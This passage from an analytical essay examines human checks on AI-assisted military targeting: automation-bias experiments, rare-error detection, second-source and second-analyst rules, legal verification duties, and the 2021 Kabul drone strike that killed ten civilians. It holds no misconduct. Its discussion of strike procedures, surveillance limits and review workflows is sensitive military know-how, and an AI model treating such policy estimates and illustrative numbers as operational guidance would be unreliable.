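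The obstacles recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI gave wrong advice. In those cases, people with no AI found the right ingredient 49 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for people who saw the suggestion immediately and 27 percent for people who met an obstacle. Across right and wrong advice combined, the obstacles made no significant difference to performance. People also tended to do best when the advice was wrong in the designs they liked and trusted least, which is a bad sign for any safeguard that works only if tired officers don't look for a way round it.

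A force with limited hours could give more of them to doubtful cases. Rastogi and colleagues worked out when this is the best policy. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI has low confidence, *t*(low) the time for each of those cases and *t*(high) the time for each of the rest. The average time per case is then

*p* × *t*(low) + (1 − *p*) × *t*(high).

If extra time improves decisions only in low-confidence cases, the best way to divide a fixed average review time is to make *t*(high) as short as the rules allow and give the rest to *t*(low). The researchers tried this on 479 people, with 25 seconds for low-confidence cases and 10 for the others. The two kinds were equally common, so the average was 17.5 seconds.

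The policy did not significantly raise overall accuracy. When the AI was unsure and wrong, people who got the longer time without an explanation were right 37.5 percent of the time, about the same as people who had 17.5 seconds for every case (36.4 percent). People who got the longer time and a label marking the AI's confidence as low were right 43.8 percent of the time. No group had the label without the policy, so the label may account for most of the improvement. People who had 25 seconds and no AI were right 61.8 percent of the time.

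In targeting, a policy that gives high-scoring cases less review time is weakest when a high score is wrong. A program that scores a warehouse highly because the lorry and phone data match would send it to the fast queue. The minimum review time should therefore depend on the surroundings as well as the score. A bakery next door and a clinic sixty metres away are good reasons for a long review, however high the score is.

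In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, proposes active checks for targeting itself. He would show analysts the software's recommendation but hide its confidence score until they have recorded a judgement. The officer who authorises the strike would then have to state in one plain sentence why the target meets the criteria at that moment, and pause if they could not. The experiments partly support recording a judgement first, but their participants answered before seeing any recommendation, whereas Talbert would hide only the score. If the benefit comes from hiding the recommendation, his version will help less. His proposal is compatible with Rastogi's result, since a low score could appear after the first judgement and trigger a second, longer look.

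Talbert expects that people under pressure will find workarounds and that some compliance will become ritual. Officers could, for example, paste the same sentence into every file. He also points out that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, most people will approve. He worries more that the software may show a commander one building and filter out the alternatives, which spending longer on that building would not reveal.

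Giving an officer more time to review a file also cannot supply information that nobody collected earlier, such as when a bakery's customers arrive. Stewart and Hinds argue in Wavell Room that slowing down helps along the whole chain of decisions, because a force can learn who lives and works around a target only by watching long enough to see people go about their lives. They cite the US strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians. The head of Central Command said afterwards that there had been no time to develop that picture.

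### When wrong nominations are rare

A reviewer checking a good target list is looking for rare errors, and people are bad at finding rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005) that established the problem. People missed the object of a visual search 7 percent of the time when it was present in half of the trials, and 30 percent of the time when it was present in 1 percent of them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it also affects radiologists and airport baggage screeners.

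People can be much worse at spotting even rarer objects. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by people playing a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

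Better software makes wrong nominations rarer, which may make each one harder to catch, but it can still leave fewer errors overall. If Wolfe's figures applied to target lists, reviewers would miss 35 errors in a list of 1,000 with 500 wrong entries, and 3 in a list of the same length with 10 wrong entries. The second list would be much safer, but human review would contribute less to that safety than an official who promises human approval is likely to claim.

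This research casts doubt on both rules. A cap reduces the number of cases a reviewer sees, but not the share that are wrong. As for minimum times, Wolfe's team later tried seven remedies, listed in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, and forcing people to respond more slowly did not help. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also produced more false alarms. Red teams use a similar technique when they plant known errors in a queue. However, *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses were hasty responses, which people corrected when they had the chance. A short period in which an officer can withdraw an approval might therefore help more than its length suggests, provided it ends before the weapon is released.

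Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed much of the tendency to miss rare targets to drifting attention, which made searches slower as well as less accurate. This gives some support to short sessions, though the experiment did not test a cap. Long review times are therefore poor evidence of careful review. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found that misses of rare targets rose among 106 people who received feedback on their answers, but did not reliably rise among 98 who received none. Officers often never learn whether a target they approved was the right one, so the effect could be weaker in strike review than in the classic experiments.

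### The West Point comparison

The AI experiments by Buçinca, Rastogi, Swaroop and their colleagues all predate 2025, and their advisers were simulations or simple statistical models whose error rates the researchers chose. The experiments are still useful evidence of how people respond to wrong advice, but their exact percentages are out of date because current software is right more often and can attach a fluent explanation to a mistake. The percentages may be too low for today's systems, since an older review of automation research found that people make more errors in response to wrong advice when the machine is consistently accurate.

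More recent work has begun to test military personnel. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Everyone in the public group was 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had 10 seconds for some images and 7 for others. After answering, they received advice that the researchers attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

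In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. Those percentages are of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and sex, the rates were about 8 and 18 percent. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when they heard that testing was still under way. The public changed their answers at almost the same rate in both cases.

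Defenders of existing procedure can fairly cite this as evidence that future officers do not simply obey a machine. It is much weaker evidence about minimum review times, because the study did not give some participants several minutes with the same images. All participants also answered before they saw the advice, which is one of the active checks, and the study did not compare this with showing the advice first. The researchers suspect that training explains the cadets' advantage but cannot prove it. The cadets were already better at the task in practice rounds, with 77 percent correct against 52 percent for the public, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did.

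The cadets also stuck with a wrong answer against correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials, and the public did so in 45.1 percent. In targeting, the equivalent is an officer who refuses a sound nomination, or who insists that a civilian aircraft is hostile when the software has correctly identified it. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew in 1988 rejected the Aegis system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot the airliner down. A rule that makes officers trust their first judgement more could prevent some deaths and cause others.

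### A test with real target folders

Laboratory researchers assign people to a time limit or an obstacle at random, so they can be fairly confident that it caused any difference in the results. But the answer to a laboratory puzzle is usually on the screen, while the fact that would show the warehouse is not a valid target may be missing from its folder. Participants lose only a small bonus if they are wrong, and nobody senior is waiting for them to finish. The times are also very short, and experiments that compare 10 seconds with 25 do not show whether a force should choose four minutes or forty. Stress may also change the results, and *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) describes the combination of rare targets, speed and stress as underexplored.

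A field test could use officers who approve targets as part of their job and folders from past operations where the force now knows whether each target was sound. The organisers would randomly assign each officer a minimum review time of one, five or twenty minutes per case. Half of the officers would record a judgement before seeing the software's recommendation, and the other half would see it at the start. The number of cases per session would vary separately, with the time per case held constant, to separate the effect of a cap from the effect of time. Wrong nominations would have to be about as rare as they are in practice. The organisers would count both sound targets refused and wrong ones approved, and would repeat the test after several weeks to see whether the checks had become perfunctory.

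Medicine offers a partial precedent. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes a hospital study that used specially chosen mammograms. The study suggests that the rarity of cancer, rather than a bad image or a careless reader, accounts for about half of the cancers radiologists miss.

The test would be large but feasible. Suppose that 2 percent of nominations are wrong and that a longer review would cut the share of wrong nominations that officers approve from 30 to 20 percent. By the usual statistical standards, the organisers would need roughly 300 wrong nominations in each group to detect the change. That means about 15,000 reviews in each group, or 30,000 in total. At an average of ten minutes each, the reviews would fill 625 eight-hour shifts, or two working weeks for about 60 officers. Differences between officers would increase the number of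 reviews needed. If the longer reviews caught no more errors, the force would do better to spend the time on finding another source.

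## Confirmation by a second source and a second analyst

An armed force can ask for two kinds of confirmation before it approves a nomination. A two-source rule requires a second piece of intelligence, such as imagery that confirms an intercepted call. A two-analyst rule requires a second person to judge the case without seeing the first person's verdict. The rules guard against different errors. In the warehouse case, a second analyst might notice a stop at a flour mill that the first analyst overlooked. But if the phone records are wrong, a second analyst who reads the same records will probably be wrong too. Correcting that error requires another source, such as an informant who has been inside the building.

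### What doctrine asks for

American doctrine comes close to both rules but does not quite require either. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell each intelligence agency to vote on a target only within its own discipline, so the National Security Agency would judge the warehouse file against its intercepts and the imagery agency against its pictures. An agency with no reporting of its own must abstain, which should stop it from endorsing a file merely because the file looks sound. But the vetting rules set no minimum number of concurring votes, so a file could reach the commander with one concur and three abstentions, which may amount to a single source. *JP 3-60* (2018) says vetting responses are meant to clarify the risk and uncertainty of a target, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike".

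The quality-control reviewer comes closest to being a second analyst. The reviewer works independently of whoever nominated the target, but mainly checks that the file meets the standards, and reads it with the conclusions already included. The vetting rules also don't require agencies to vote before seeing one another's votes, which they enter in a shared database. NATO has a similar quality-control step, in which staff assess the accuracy of the intelligence and the credibility of its sources. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, expects software to have trouble taking over this step because credibility is hard to reduce to a formula.

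*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) proposes more specific checks for machine nominations. An operator can test plausibility by looking at the proposed target and some of the data behind it and asking whether it seems right. Or the operator can check a feature that the software has not used. Wolf's example is the reported check on Lavender, an Israeli program that rated Gaza's residents, in which operators confirmed only that the person was male. If a program scored the warehouse on lorries and phones, an analyst might look for armed guards or ask who pays the rent.

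As software takes in more data, fewer features are left that it has not already used. When a system fuses as many sources as Maven does, an analyst who checks a nomination against one of those sources may be repeating part of the system's work.

### Two reports, one error

Suppose the list of the rocket unit's phones is out of date, and two of the phones now belong to men who deliver flour. Months ago those phones often connected near a depot, so an analyst entered it in the database as a rocket depot. Drone video later shows lorries driving from the depot to the warehouse, and the phones turn up at the warehouse too. The approving officer sees that imagery and signals intelligence from two agencies agree, but both findings depend on the same outdated phone list.

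Fused data makes this hard to spot. An officer who sees a rocket depot on the map would have to trace the entry back through the database to learn why anyone labeled it that way. Even when somebody finds the mistake, the correction may not reach the targeting database, as reportedly happened with an analyst's correction in the 2026 Iran war.

A second source can also be independent of the first but confirm the wrong thing. Sari cites Habsora, an Israeli system that suggests targets, as an example of software that helps corroborate nominations. It reportedly compares telecommunications, imagery and location data to check, for instance, that a flagged phone number is at a particular address. A match is good evidence of where the phone is, but very little evidence of whether its owner is a fighter. A satellite picture of lorries at the warehouse has the same weakness because it confirms only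 that the lorries were there, which nobody doubted.

Some assumed numbers give an idea of how much this matters. Let *w* be the share of nominations that are wrong, *g* the share of right nominations that a second check passes, and *b* the share of wrong ones that it passes. The share of approved targets that are wrong is then

*w* × *b* / (*w* × *b* + (1 − *w*) × *g*).

Of 100 nominations, 10 are wrong, and the check passes 95 percent of the right ones. It passes 20 percent of the wrong ones if it is independent of the first source, and 90 percent if it shares that source's error.

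| Second check | Right targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Shares the first source's error | 85.5 | 9 | 9.5% |
| Shares the error in half of the wrong cases | 85.5 | 5.5 | 6.0% |
| Independent | 85.5 | 2 | 2.3% |
| Two independent checks | 81.2 | 0.4 | 0.5% |

A check prone to the same error as the original nomination is nearly worthless. It removes one wrong target but also 4.5 real ones. It may even do harm, because the officer sees two sources in the file and has less reason to look further.

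The independent check does far better, but it doesn't fully answer the opponents' argument from scale. In their hypothetical example, it would still let through 20 mistaken strikes a day, twice as many as before the force had the software.

### Evidence from double reading

Medicine has better data on second checks than the military has published, because doctors usually find out eventually who was ill. In breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used the records of 1,119,191 women in England to compare second readers who could see the first reader's decision with those who could not.

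When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second reader disagreed 38.6 percent of the time if that decision was hidden and 33.0 percent if it was visible. When the first reader had seen nothing wrong, hiding the decision made almost no difference. Readers therefore seem to copy a colleague's decision to recall more than a decision not to. This is a bad sign for targeting, because every nomination, like a recall, is a positive finding.

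Hiding the first reader's decision from the second reader had a small benefit. Among the women whom the centres finally recalled, 22.1 percent had cancer when the second reader worked blind and 20.6 percent when the second reader did not. This difference may have other causes, since most centres used only one of the two methods. First readers, who had no earlier decision to copy, also recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader worked blind. But the decision is easy to hide. The English screening software shows the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion.

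A machine's suggestion can have a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

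Radiologists do not always defer to software, though. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four second readers the marks that a first reader, either a radiologist or an AI program, had made on mammograms from 220 women. The second readers had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong reading if it came from the AI, but they also dismissed 13 of the AI's correct findings of cancer. They corrected more errors when they knew whether a radiologist or the AI had made the first reading. They had read a summary of the program's accuracy and common failures beforehand, whereas the participants in Dratsch's experiment had just seen ten correct suggestions. That may explain the opposite results. If so, second analysts in targeting should learn how their software tends to fail before they judge its nominations.

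Across both kinds of first reader, the second readers still upheld 201 of 394 false alarms (51 percent), along with 303 of 316 correct findings of cancer (96 percent). At those rates, about 5.6 percent of approved targets in the worked example would be wrong, roughly midway between the figures for the independent check and the check that shares the first source's error. The rates are only a rough guide because the study took place at one centre and used far more cancers than a normal screening clinic would see.

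Fingerprint examiners did much better. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), 156 examiners compared crime-scene prints with candidates from an automated search of an FBI database. The search is a fair parallel to machine nomination because a large database can contain very similar prints from the wrong person. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.2 percent of their answers on non-matching pairs, and no two examiners made the same false match. This is encouraging for a two-analyst rule, but there were only a couple of dozen false matches, and one examiner made most of them. Examiners also wrongly ruled out some matching prints, and a different examiner repeated 15 percent of those errors.

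Hiding the software's result from a human reviewer is harder in targeting than in medicine. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read every mammogram without the AI's result and saw it only at a later meeting about doubtful cases. A targeting analyst who reviews only nominated targets already knows that the software selected each one, even if the screen hides the score. To prevent this, a force would have to mix in similar buildings that the software did not nominate.

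These studies test a second analyst who looks at the same evidence as the first. What happens to women after a recall is a better guide to the value of a second source. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 Dutch screening examinations, each read by two radiologists who could not see each other's decisions. The radiologists recalled 3,540 women, and further examination found cancer in 698 of them. A different kind of test thus cleared four out of five women whom at least one radiologist had flagged. The proportion won't carry over to targets, because radiologists recall women on slight suspicion, knowing that more tests will follow. Targeting also has no test as conclusive as a biopsy, and an enemy might plant false evidence for both sources at once.

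### Who has to verify, and when

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Lawyers generally regard the rule as also binding on states that have not joined the treaty. The rule does not specify how many sources or analysts verification requires, and scholars disagree about where in the process it belongs.

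Israel's legal defenders say much of this confirmation happens after the software has finished. According to an article in JUSTICE, a magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, the legal advisers who then review a target check the factual claims as well as the law.

Wolf argues that the duty to verify begins long before an operator sees a nomination. By then, someone has decided which groups or objects are lawful targets, whether to use software to find them, which features the software should look for and what score is high enough. Afterwards, someone has to find the target. A mistake at any of these points can kill a civilian. Wolf gives the example of a force that carefully establishes that a factory is a lawful target, then orders its pilots to bomb from so high up that they cannot tell it from civilian factories nearby. If the law covered only the decision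 about the factory, that order would be lawful. On this view, the staff who set the score threshold share the duty to verify, and a second analyst at the end does not relieve them of it.

The first precaution Wolf suggests is to measure how often the chosen features pick out civilians. This rate affects what the law requires, because "feasible" allows for military disadvantages. Wolf treats a precaution as feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs those disadvantages. Halving a program's errors protects many more people if it is wrong in 20% of cases than if it is wrong in 1%. The same second check could therefore be compulsory for one program and optional for another, and a force cannot know which applies without measuring its error rate.

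In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari divides the duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the target's legal status, and confirming that the target about to be struck is the one that was assessed. Rocket launchers are lawful targets, but the attacker must still establish whether a particular vehicle is a launcher or an ice-cream van. When a person chooses the target in advance, as with a decision-support system, the attacker can complete all four tasks before launching a weapon.

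Sari disagrees with the ICRC's position that machines may inform legal judgements but not make them. Sari argues that collecting data and matching it to a profile are already part of verification, and that nothing in Article 57 reserves them for people. The dispute is about autonomous weapons, but it also affects whether an automated cross-check like Habsora's could count as the second confirmation. Under Sari's reasoning it could, provided the operator can predict how the check will perform and account for it afterwards, while under the ICRC's view the officer would still have to decide what the match proves.

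### Real targets that escape

Commanders can object that a two-source rule protects the enemy, because it also rejects real targets. The independent check in the worked example rejects 4.5 of the 90 real targets, and a stricter rule can reject many more. Wolf imagines a profile where 99 percent of complete matches are fighters, but only half of all fighters match completely. A force that required a complete match would misidentify very few people as fighters but miss half of the real ones.

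The Dutch screening figures also suggest that requiring two analysts to agree would cause some genuine targets to be missed. Either reader could trigger a recall in that programme, and only the second reader spotted 82 of the 698 cancers. If both readers had had to agree, as a two-analyst rule for targets would require, the programme would have missed at least those 82, or about 12 percent. It would also have avoided at least 530 false alarms. Some military targets may never produce a second source, such as a commander who stays off the phone and appears in only one informant's report.

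For a deliberate target, a failed check need not be final. The force can collect more intelligence on the warehouse and strike it next week if a drone films rockets being unloaded. The objection is stronger for a launcher that will be gone in ten minutes.

Wolf's work suggests how to write an exception. Some features make something a lawful target, as when a launcher raises a missile to fire. Others, such as a phone's location or a lorry's route, are only correlated with being one. A force could let commanders act on one clear view of a launcher preparing to fire, but require a second source before any strike when the case consists entirely of correlations. Commanders could then strike many urgent targets without waiting for a second source, but could not strike the warehouse on the evidence of phones and lorries alone.

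The two-analyst rule also takes staff time. At ten minutes a case, two officers on eight-hour shifts can decide 96 cases if they work separately but only 48 if both must judge every case. When the two disagree, someone has to settle the case. English screening centres send split decisions to a third reader or a group. Without a similar procedure, a commander in a hurry could pick the more convenient verdict.

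### Measuring independence

To find out whether its second checks are independent, a force would need to log the original report, sensor or database entry behind every source in a target folder, so that staff could count origins instead of reports. It would also need to log when each analyst recorded a verdict and when that analyst first saw the software's score or a colleague's view.

With those records, the force could test the checks on places whose true function it has since learned. Suppose that, of 1,000 buildings that turned out to be civilian, the software nominates 100, and analysts working blind from other sources would also approve 100 of the 1,000. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, about 10 buildings should appear on both lists. An overlap of 60 would point to a shared cause. A civilian building with high walls and guards may mislead everyone even if they share no data,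 so the comparison should be between buildings that are about equally hard to judge.

Staff can run an easier test without knowing the truth about any building. They copy the database, delete one entry from the copy, such as the rocket unit's phone list, and rerun the nominations that supposedly have two sources. If the warehouse loses both sources at once, both relied on the deleted entry and should count as one.

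## Re-checking the target and the civilians nearby before the strike

A strike may take place hours or months after an officer approves the target. By then the evidence may be out of date, even if two independent sources agreed that a warehouse held rockets. Armed groups move their stockpiles, owners rent buildings to new tenants, and families fleeing fighting elsewhere shelter wherever they can. The collateral damage estimate can also become outdated, because it depends on assumptions about who will be nearby.

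Some of these facts change much faster than others. Suppose that 1 percent of the buildings on a target list change their use each month. After a year, about 11 percent of the list is wrong. Now suppose that people enter the warehouse yard at random, once every 20 minutes on average. If the yard was empty when a crew last looked, the chance that somebody has entered it *t* minutes later is 1 − e^(−*t*/20), which is about 2 percent after 30 seconds, 10 percent after two minutes and 95 percent after an hour. Last week's photograph may therefore still be decent evidence of what the warehouse is, but not of who is in the yard.

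A force has to check whether the target still matches its description in the file, and who is there now. *“Mistakes” in War* (2024), a law article co-written by the journalist Azmat Khan, recounts two NATO strikes on Yugoslavia in 1999 that each went wrong on one of these points. An American bomber crew with an outdated map destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, believing it to be a Yugoslav government supply office (China and Serbia reject the claim that this was an error). Watching the street for passers-by would not have revealed that the map was outdated. At Grdelica, a pilot bombed the intended railway bridge without knowing that a train was about to cross it, and the bomb hit the train. The pilot saw that the bridge was still standing and fired a second bomb, which also hit the train. Ten people died.

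American procedure is more explicit about rechecking the target than about rechecking for people nearby. When staff revalidate a target for the attack, they check its lawfulness, whether it still serves the commander's objectives, whether its location is accurate, and how the strike would affect other friendly operations. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2021) does not list a new count of the people nearby among these checks.

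### How a last look works

The final check before a drone strike usually begins well before the launch. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* describes an arrangement in which one drone watches the target in advance for civilians in and around it. During the attack, a second drone searches the surrounding area for people who might wander in, while the first concentrates on delivering the weapon. This division of labour matters because a crew keeping its camera on a car sees very little of the street.

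Live video shows only what the camera's angle and resolution allow, and a few minutes of it do not establish who normally uses a place. Learning the local "pattern of life" requires watching for longer, as Stewart and Hinds recommend. Software can search a month of recorded video in minutes, but video recorded a month ago does not show customers who started coming to the bakery last week.

Phone signals can help confirm that a wanted person is present, but they locate only the phone, which its owner may have lent to someone else. They are less reliable for detecting civilians, since small children don't carry phones. A signal can also be hours old, and in Gaza Israeli forces reportedly struck homes after the intended target had left.

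The information continues to go out of date after launch. A missile from a nearby drone may arrive in well under a minute. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes 67 minutes to cover 1,000 kilometres, and at the rate assumed above, the warehouse yard would stay empty for that long only about 4 percent of the time. With some laser-guided missiles, the crew can move the laser spot to empty ground if a child appears, but the missile needs time to turn, so late in its flight it can no longer be diverted. Some other weapons fly to fixed coordinates and can't be given new instructions after launch, so the last useful check is the one made before launch.

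Delaying a strike can spare civilians. Around 28 August 2021, an American drone crew was watching a compound in Jalalabad, Afghanistan, that held a planner for ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. The crew reportedly waited until the planner's wife and children had left, then used a missile that kills with blades instead of an explosive. This second-hand account comes from the former weapons inspector Scott Ritter, quoted on the website Geographical Imaginations (2023).

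### Where nobody can look

Walls and roofs hide people from drones. Lewis, a researcher who has studied civilian casualties for the US military, told PBS in *Systemic shortfalls obscure true civilian cost of U.S. airstrikes against ISIS* that a force striking a building does not know who is inside, and afterwards does not know what the strike did to them. Analysts can count people entering and leaving, but the count is reliable only if they started when the building was empty. Otherwise it misses people who were already inside, such as a family that entered before the drone arrived.

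Large opening attacks with long-range missiles are the other hard case. Watching 1,000 targets for 20 minutes each in a single day would take 14 drones over their targets around the clock. But many of the strikes land together in the first hours, so a force would need more drones at once, and enemy air defences may keep them away altogether. A far more thorough watch, with six drones on each target for eight hours, would take 2,000 drones in the air all day. For most fixed targets in such an attack, planners therefore have to rely almost entirely on checking the target's identity, and to reduce the risk to people in cruder ways, such as hitting an office block at night.

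### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

American forces had about as much surveillance as a last look could ask for in Kabul, and they still killed ten civilians.

Three days earlier, an ISIS-K suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, where US troops were evacuating people before their final withdrawal. In the 36 hours before the drone strike, commanders received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further attacks, some of them contradictory. There were repeated references to a white Toyota Corolla. According to U.S. Central Command (2021), as many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound that analysts linked to ISIS-K when a white Corolla stopped there at 8:52 a.m.

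The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an engineer who worked for a Californian aid group. The New York Times later found that the supposed safe house was the home of Ahmadi's boss, and that Ahmadi had gone there to collect a laptop. The drones followed the car as he drove colleagues around the city and loaded canisters of water to take home to his family. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) reports that analysts judged that a package contained explosives because of its size and how carefully Ahmadi handled it. They also took his roundabout route as an attempt to avoid cameras.

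At 4:51 p.m. Ahmadi backed the car into a walled courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. Someone shut the gate behind it, and the team judged that person to be part of the plot too. One official told investigators that by then new intelligence suggested the attack would not come until the next day, but the team worried about losing the car. The car was now stationary, and they thought the walls would protect pedestrians in the street. A Hellfire missile hit it at 4:53.

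The car had been under surveillance for eight hours, but by Central Command's timings, the team had about two minutes to look at the courtyard with the car in it. The strike cell, which Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* places in Qatar, reported two adult men in the courtyard. The missile killed three men and seven children. The Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Responding to Kabul Strike Investigation* (2021) lists their names, including those of Malika, who was three, and Hayat, who was two.

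Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, found that a child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch, but nobody in the strike cell noticed. Said told reporters that the child was "100% not obvious" and that a viewer would have had to be looking for one (Stars and Stripes, 2021). In *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*, Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand report that the CIA alerted the military to civilians, possibly including children in the car, just after the missile had left the drone. Their sources could not establish whether the military had told the CIA that it was about to fire, which matters because an observer who doesn't know that a launch is imminent has no reason to hurry a warning.

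Said's team interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had taken part in the strike. The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) concludes that the assessments of the car and of who was in the target area were both wrong. It attributes the deaths to execution errors, confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for what one already believes) and breakdowns in communication. It found no violation of the law of war. Said recommended procedures against confirmation bias, including a red team, as well as wider sharing of information during a mission and a review of how strike cells check for civilians. According to Margulies, in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, Said also thought that the lack of high-resolution video had played a part. Margulies argues that a commander who relies on the video available does not normally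 break the law, but that states have a duty to fix such shortages before crews have to rely on blurred video.

Khan's article added details from 66 partly redacted pages of an earlier Central Command investigation, which The New York Times obtained by suing. Within 20 minutes of the strike, members of the strike team learned that analysts had seen possible civilian casualties. Within three hours, analysts who went through the footage frame by frame had concluded that three children were dead. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* quotes a witness who heard after about 25 minutes that civilians had been "masked in the courtyard". The pages also note that rockets hit the airport the next day, fired from about 200 metres from the compound where the surveillance of Ahmadi began. Times journalists identified the launch vehicle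 as a white Toyota. It may well be that the intelligence about a Corolla was right and the drones were following a different one.

General Frank McKenzie, the head of Central Command, said that the strike was not rushed but that there had been no time to develop a pattern of life. Both statements can be true, because the team had followed the car for eight hours, but the car had only just reached the household, which left no time to learn about the people there. Said cautioned against drawing general lessons from such an unusual day. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* rejects that caution. The threat to the airport was unusual, but any team that has spent a day convincing itself about a suspect is badly placed to look for innocent people nearby. In Kabul, the team judged who was a civilian by what it already believed about the car, and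 so took the person at the gate for an accomplice.

A separate observer might have done better if told nothing about the suspect and required to report every person in view. Even that observer could have missed the child, since people are poor at spotting things that rarely appear, and presumably most final checks find nobody. Still, if anyone had seen the child and the team had held fire, the whole family might have lived, even though the intelligence about Ahmadi was wrong. A check for people can stop a strike on a mistaken target even when nobody has discovered the mistake.

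### Wrong targets and unseen civilians

Lewis, who worked at the research organisation CNA, distinguishes two main ways civilians die in strikes in remarks on its *Larry Lewis* page. One is collateral damage, where the force attacks what it considers a valid target and civilians are in the area, and the other is misidentification, where it attacks the wrong target. A last check for people in the area mainly addresses collateral damage. It helps with misidentification only when the crew sees something that contradicts the target file, such as children playing around a supposed bomb factory.

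The balance between the two depends on the kind of war. Lewis's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a paper for the Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis division of the US Joint Staff, draws on four years of research on Afghanistan, Iraq and other operations. In Afghanistan the enemy wore no uniform and lived in villages. This made positive identification harder and led US forces to rely more on self-defence. In July 2002 an American gunship crew saw gunfire from the ground and attacked a wedding party. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the enemy was mostly a uniformed army away from towns. An outside assessment that Lewis cites judged the pre-planned attacks relatively good at sparing civilians, and the main concern was hurried strikes on leaders in cities. Later in Iraq, the main cause of civilian casualties was soldiers at checkpoints and in convoys shooting at drivers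 they took for attackers. These shootings caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005.

From mid-2009, commanders in Afghanistan pressed troops to show "tactical patience", waiting and watching when the situation allowed. The coalition then caused fewer civilian casualties, and the airstrikes that did harm civilians harmed fewer on average. Lewis found no apparent harm to the mission and no increase in the coalition's own losses. This is the best evidence in favor of waiting, but training and rules changed at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from watching longer. Weaker directives in 2007 and 2008 had failed to stop the worst incidents.

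*“Mistakes” in War* draws on more than 1,300 of the US military's own assessments of reported civilian harm from airstrikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Such records probably understate misidentification, because a command that still believes it hit the right target has no reason to record a mistake. For 19 days after the Kabul strike, American officials accepted that bystanders might have died but did not admit that Ahmadi was the wrong man, so a tally made then would have counted the strike as collateral damage. The strike was recognized as a misidentification only after journalists had interviewed Ahmadi's colleagues and relatives, and few of the deaths in Iraq and Syria received that much attention. Deaths of civilians whom the attackers did not see also go uncounted when they happen inside buildings that nobody visits afterwards.

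### Data-age rules, alerts and hard stops

A data-age rule limits how old a piece of evidence may be when a commander acts on it. US commands already set an expiry date for the intelligence on a listed target, but one date for a whole folder is too crude. If it suits the building's location, it is far too generous for the neighbours. Separate limits for the warehouse might look like this (the numbers are illustrative):

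| Fact in the folder | What could make it wrong | Oldest acceptable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Location and outline | A mapping error, demolition | 1 year |
| What the building is used for | A new tenant, an emptied store | 30 days |
| What stands nearby | A new clinic, a school in a private house | 7 days |
| Who is there | Anyone arriving | Live, until the weapon can no longer be diverted |

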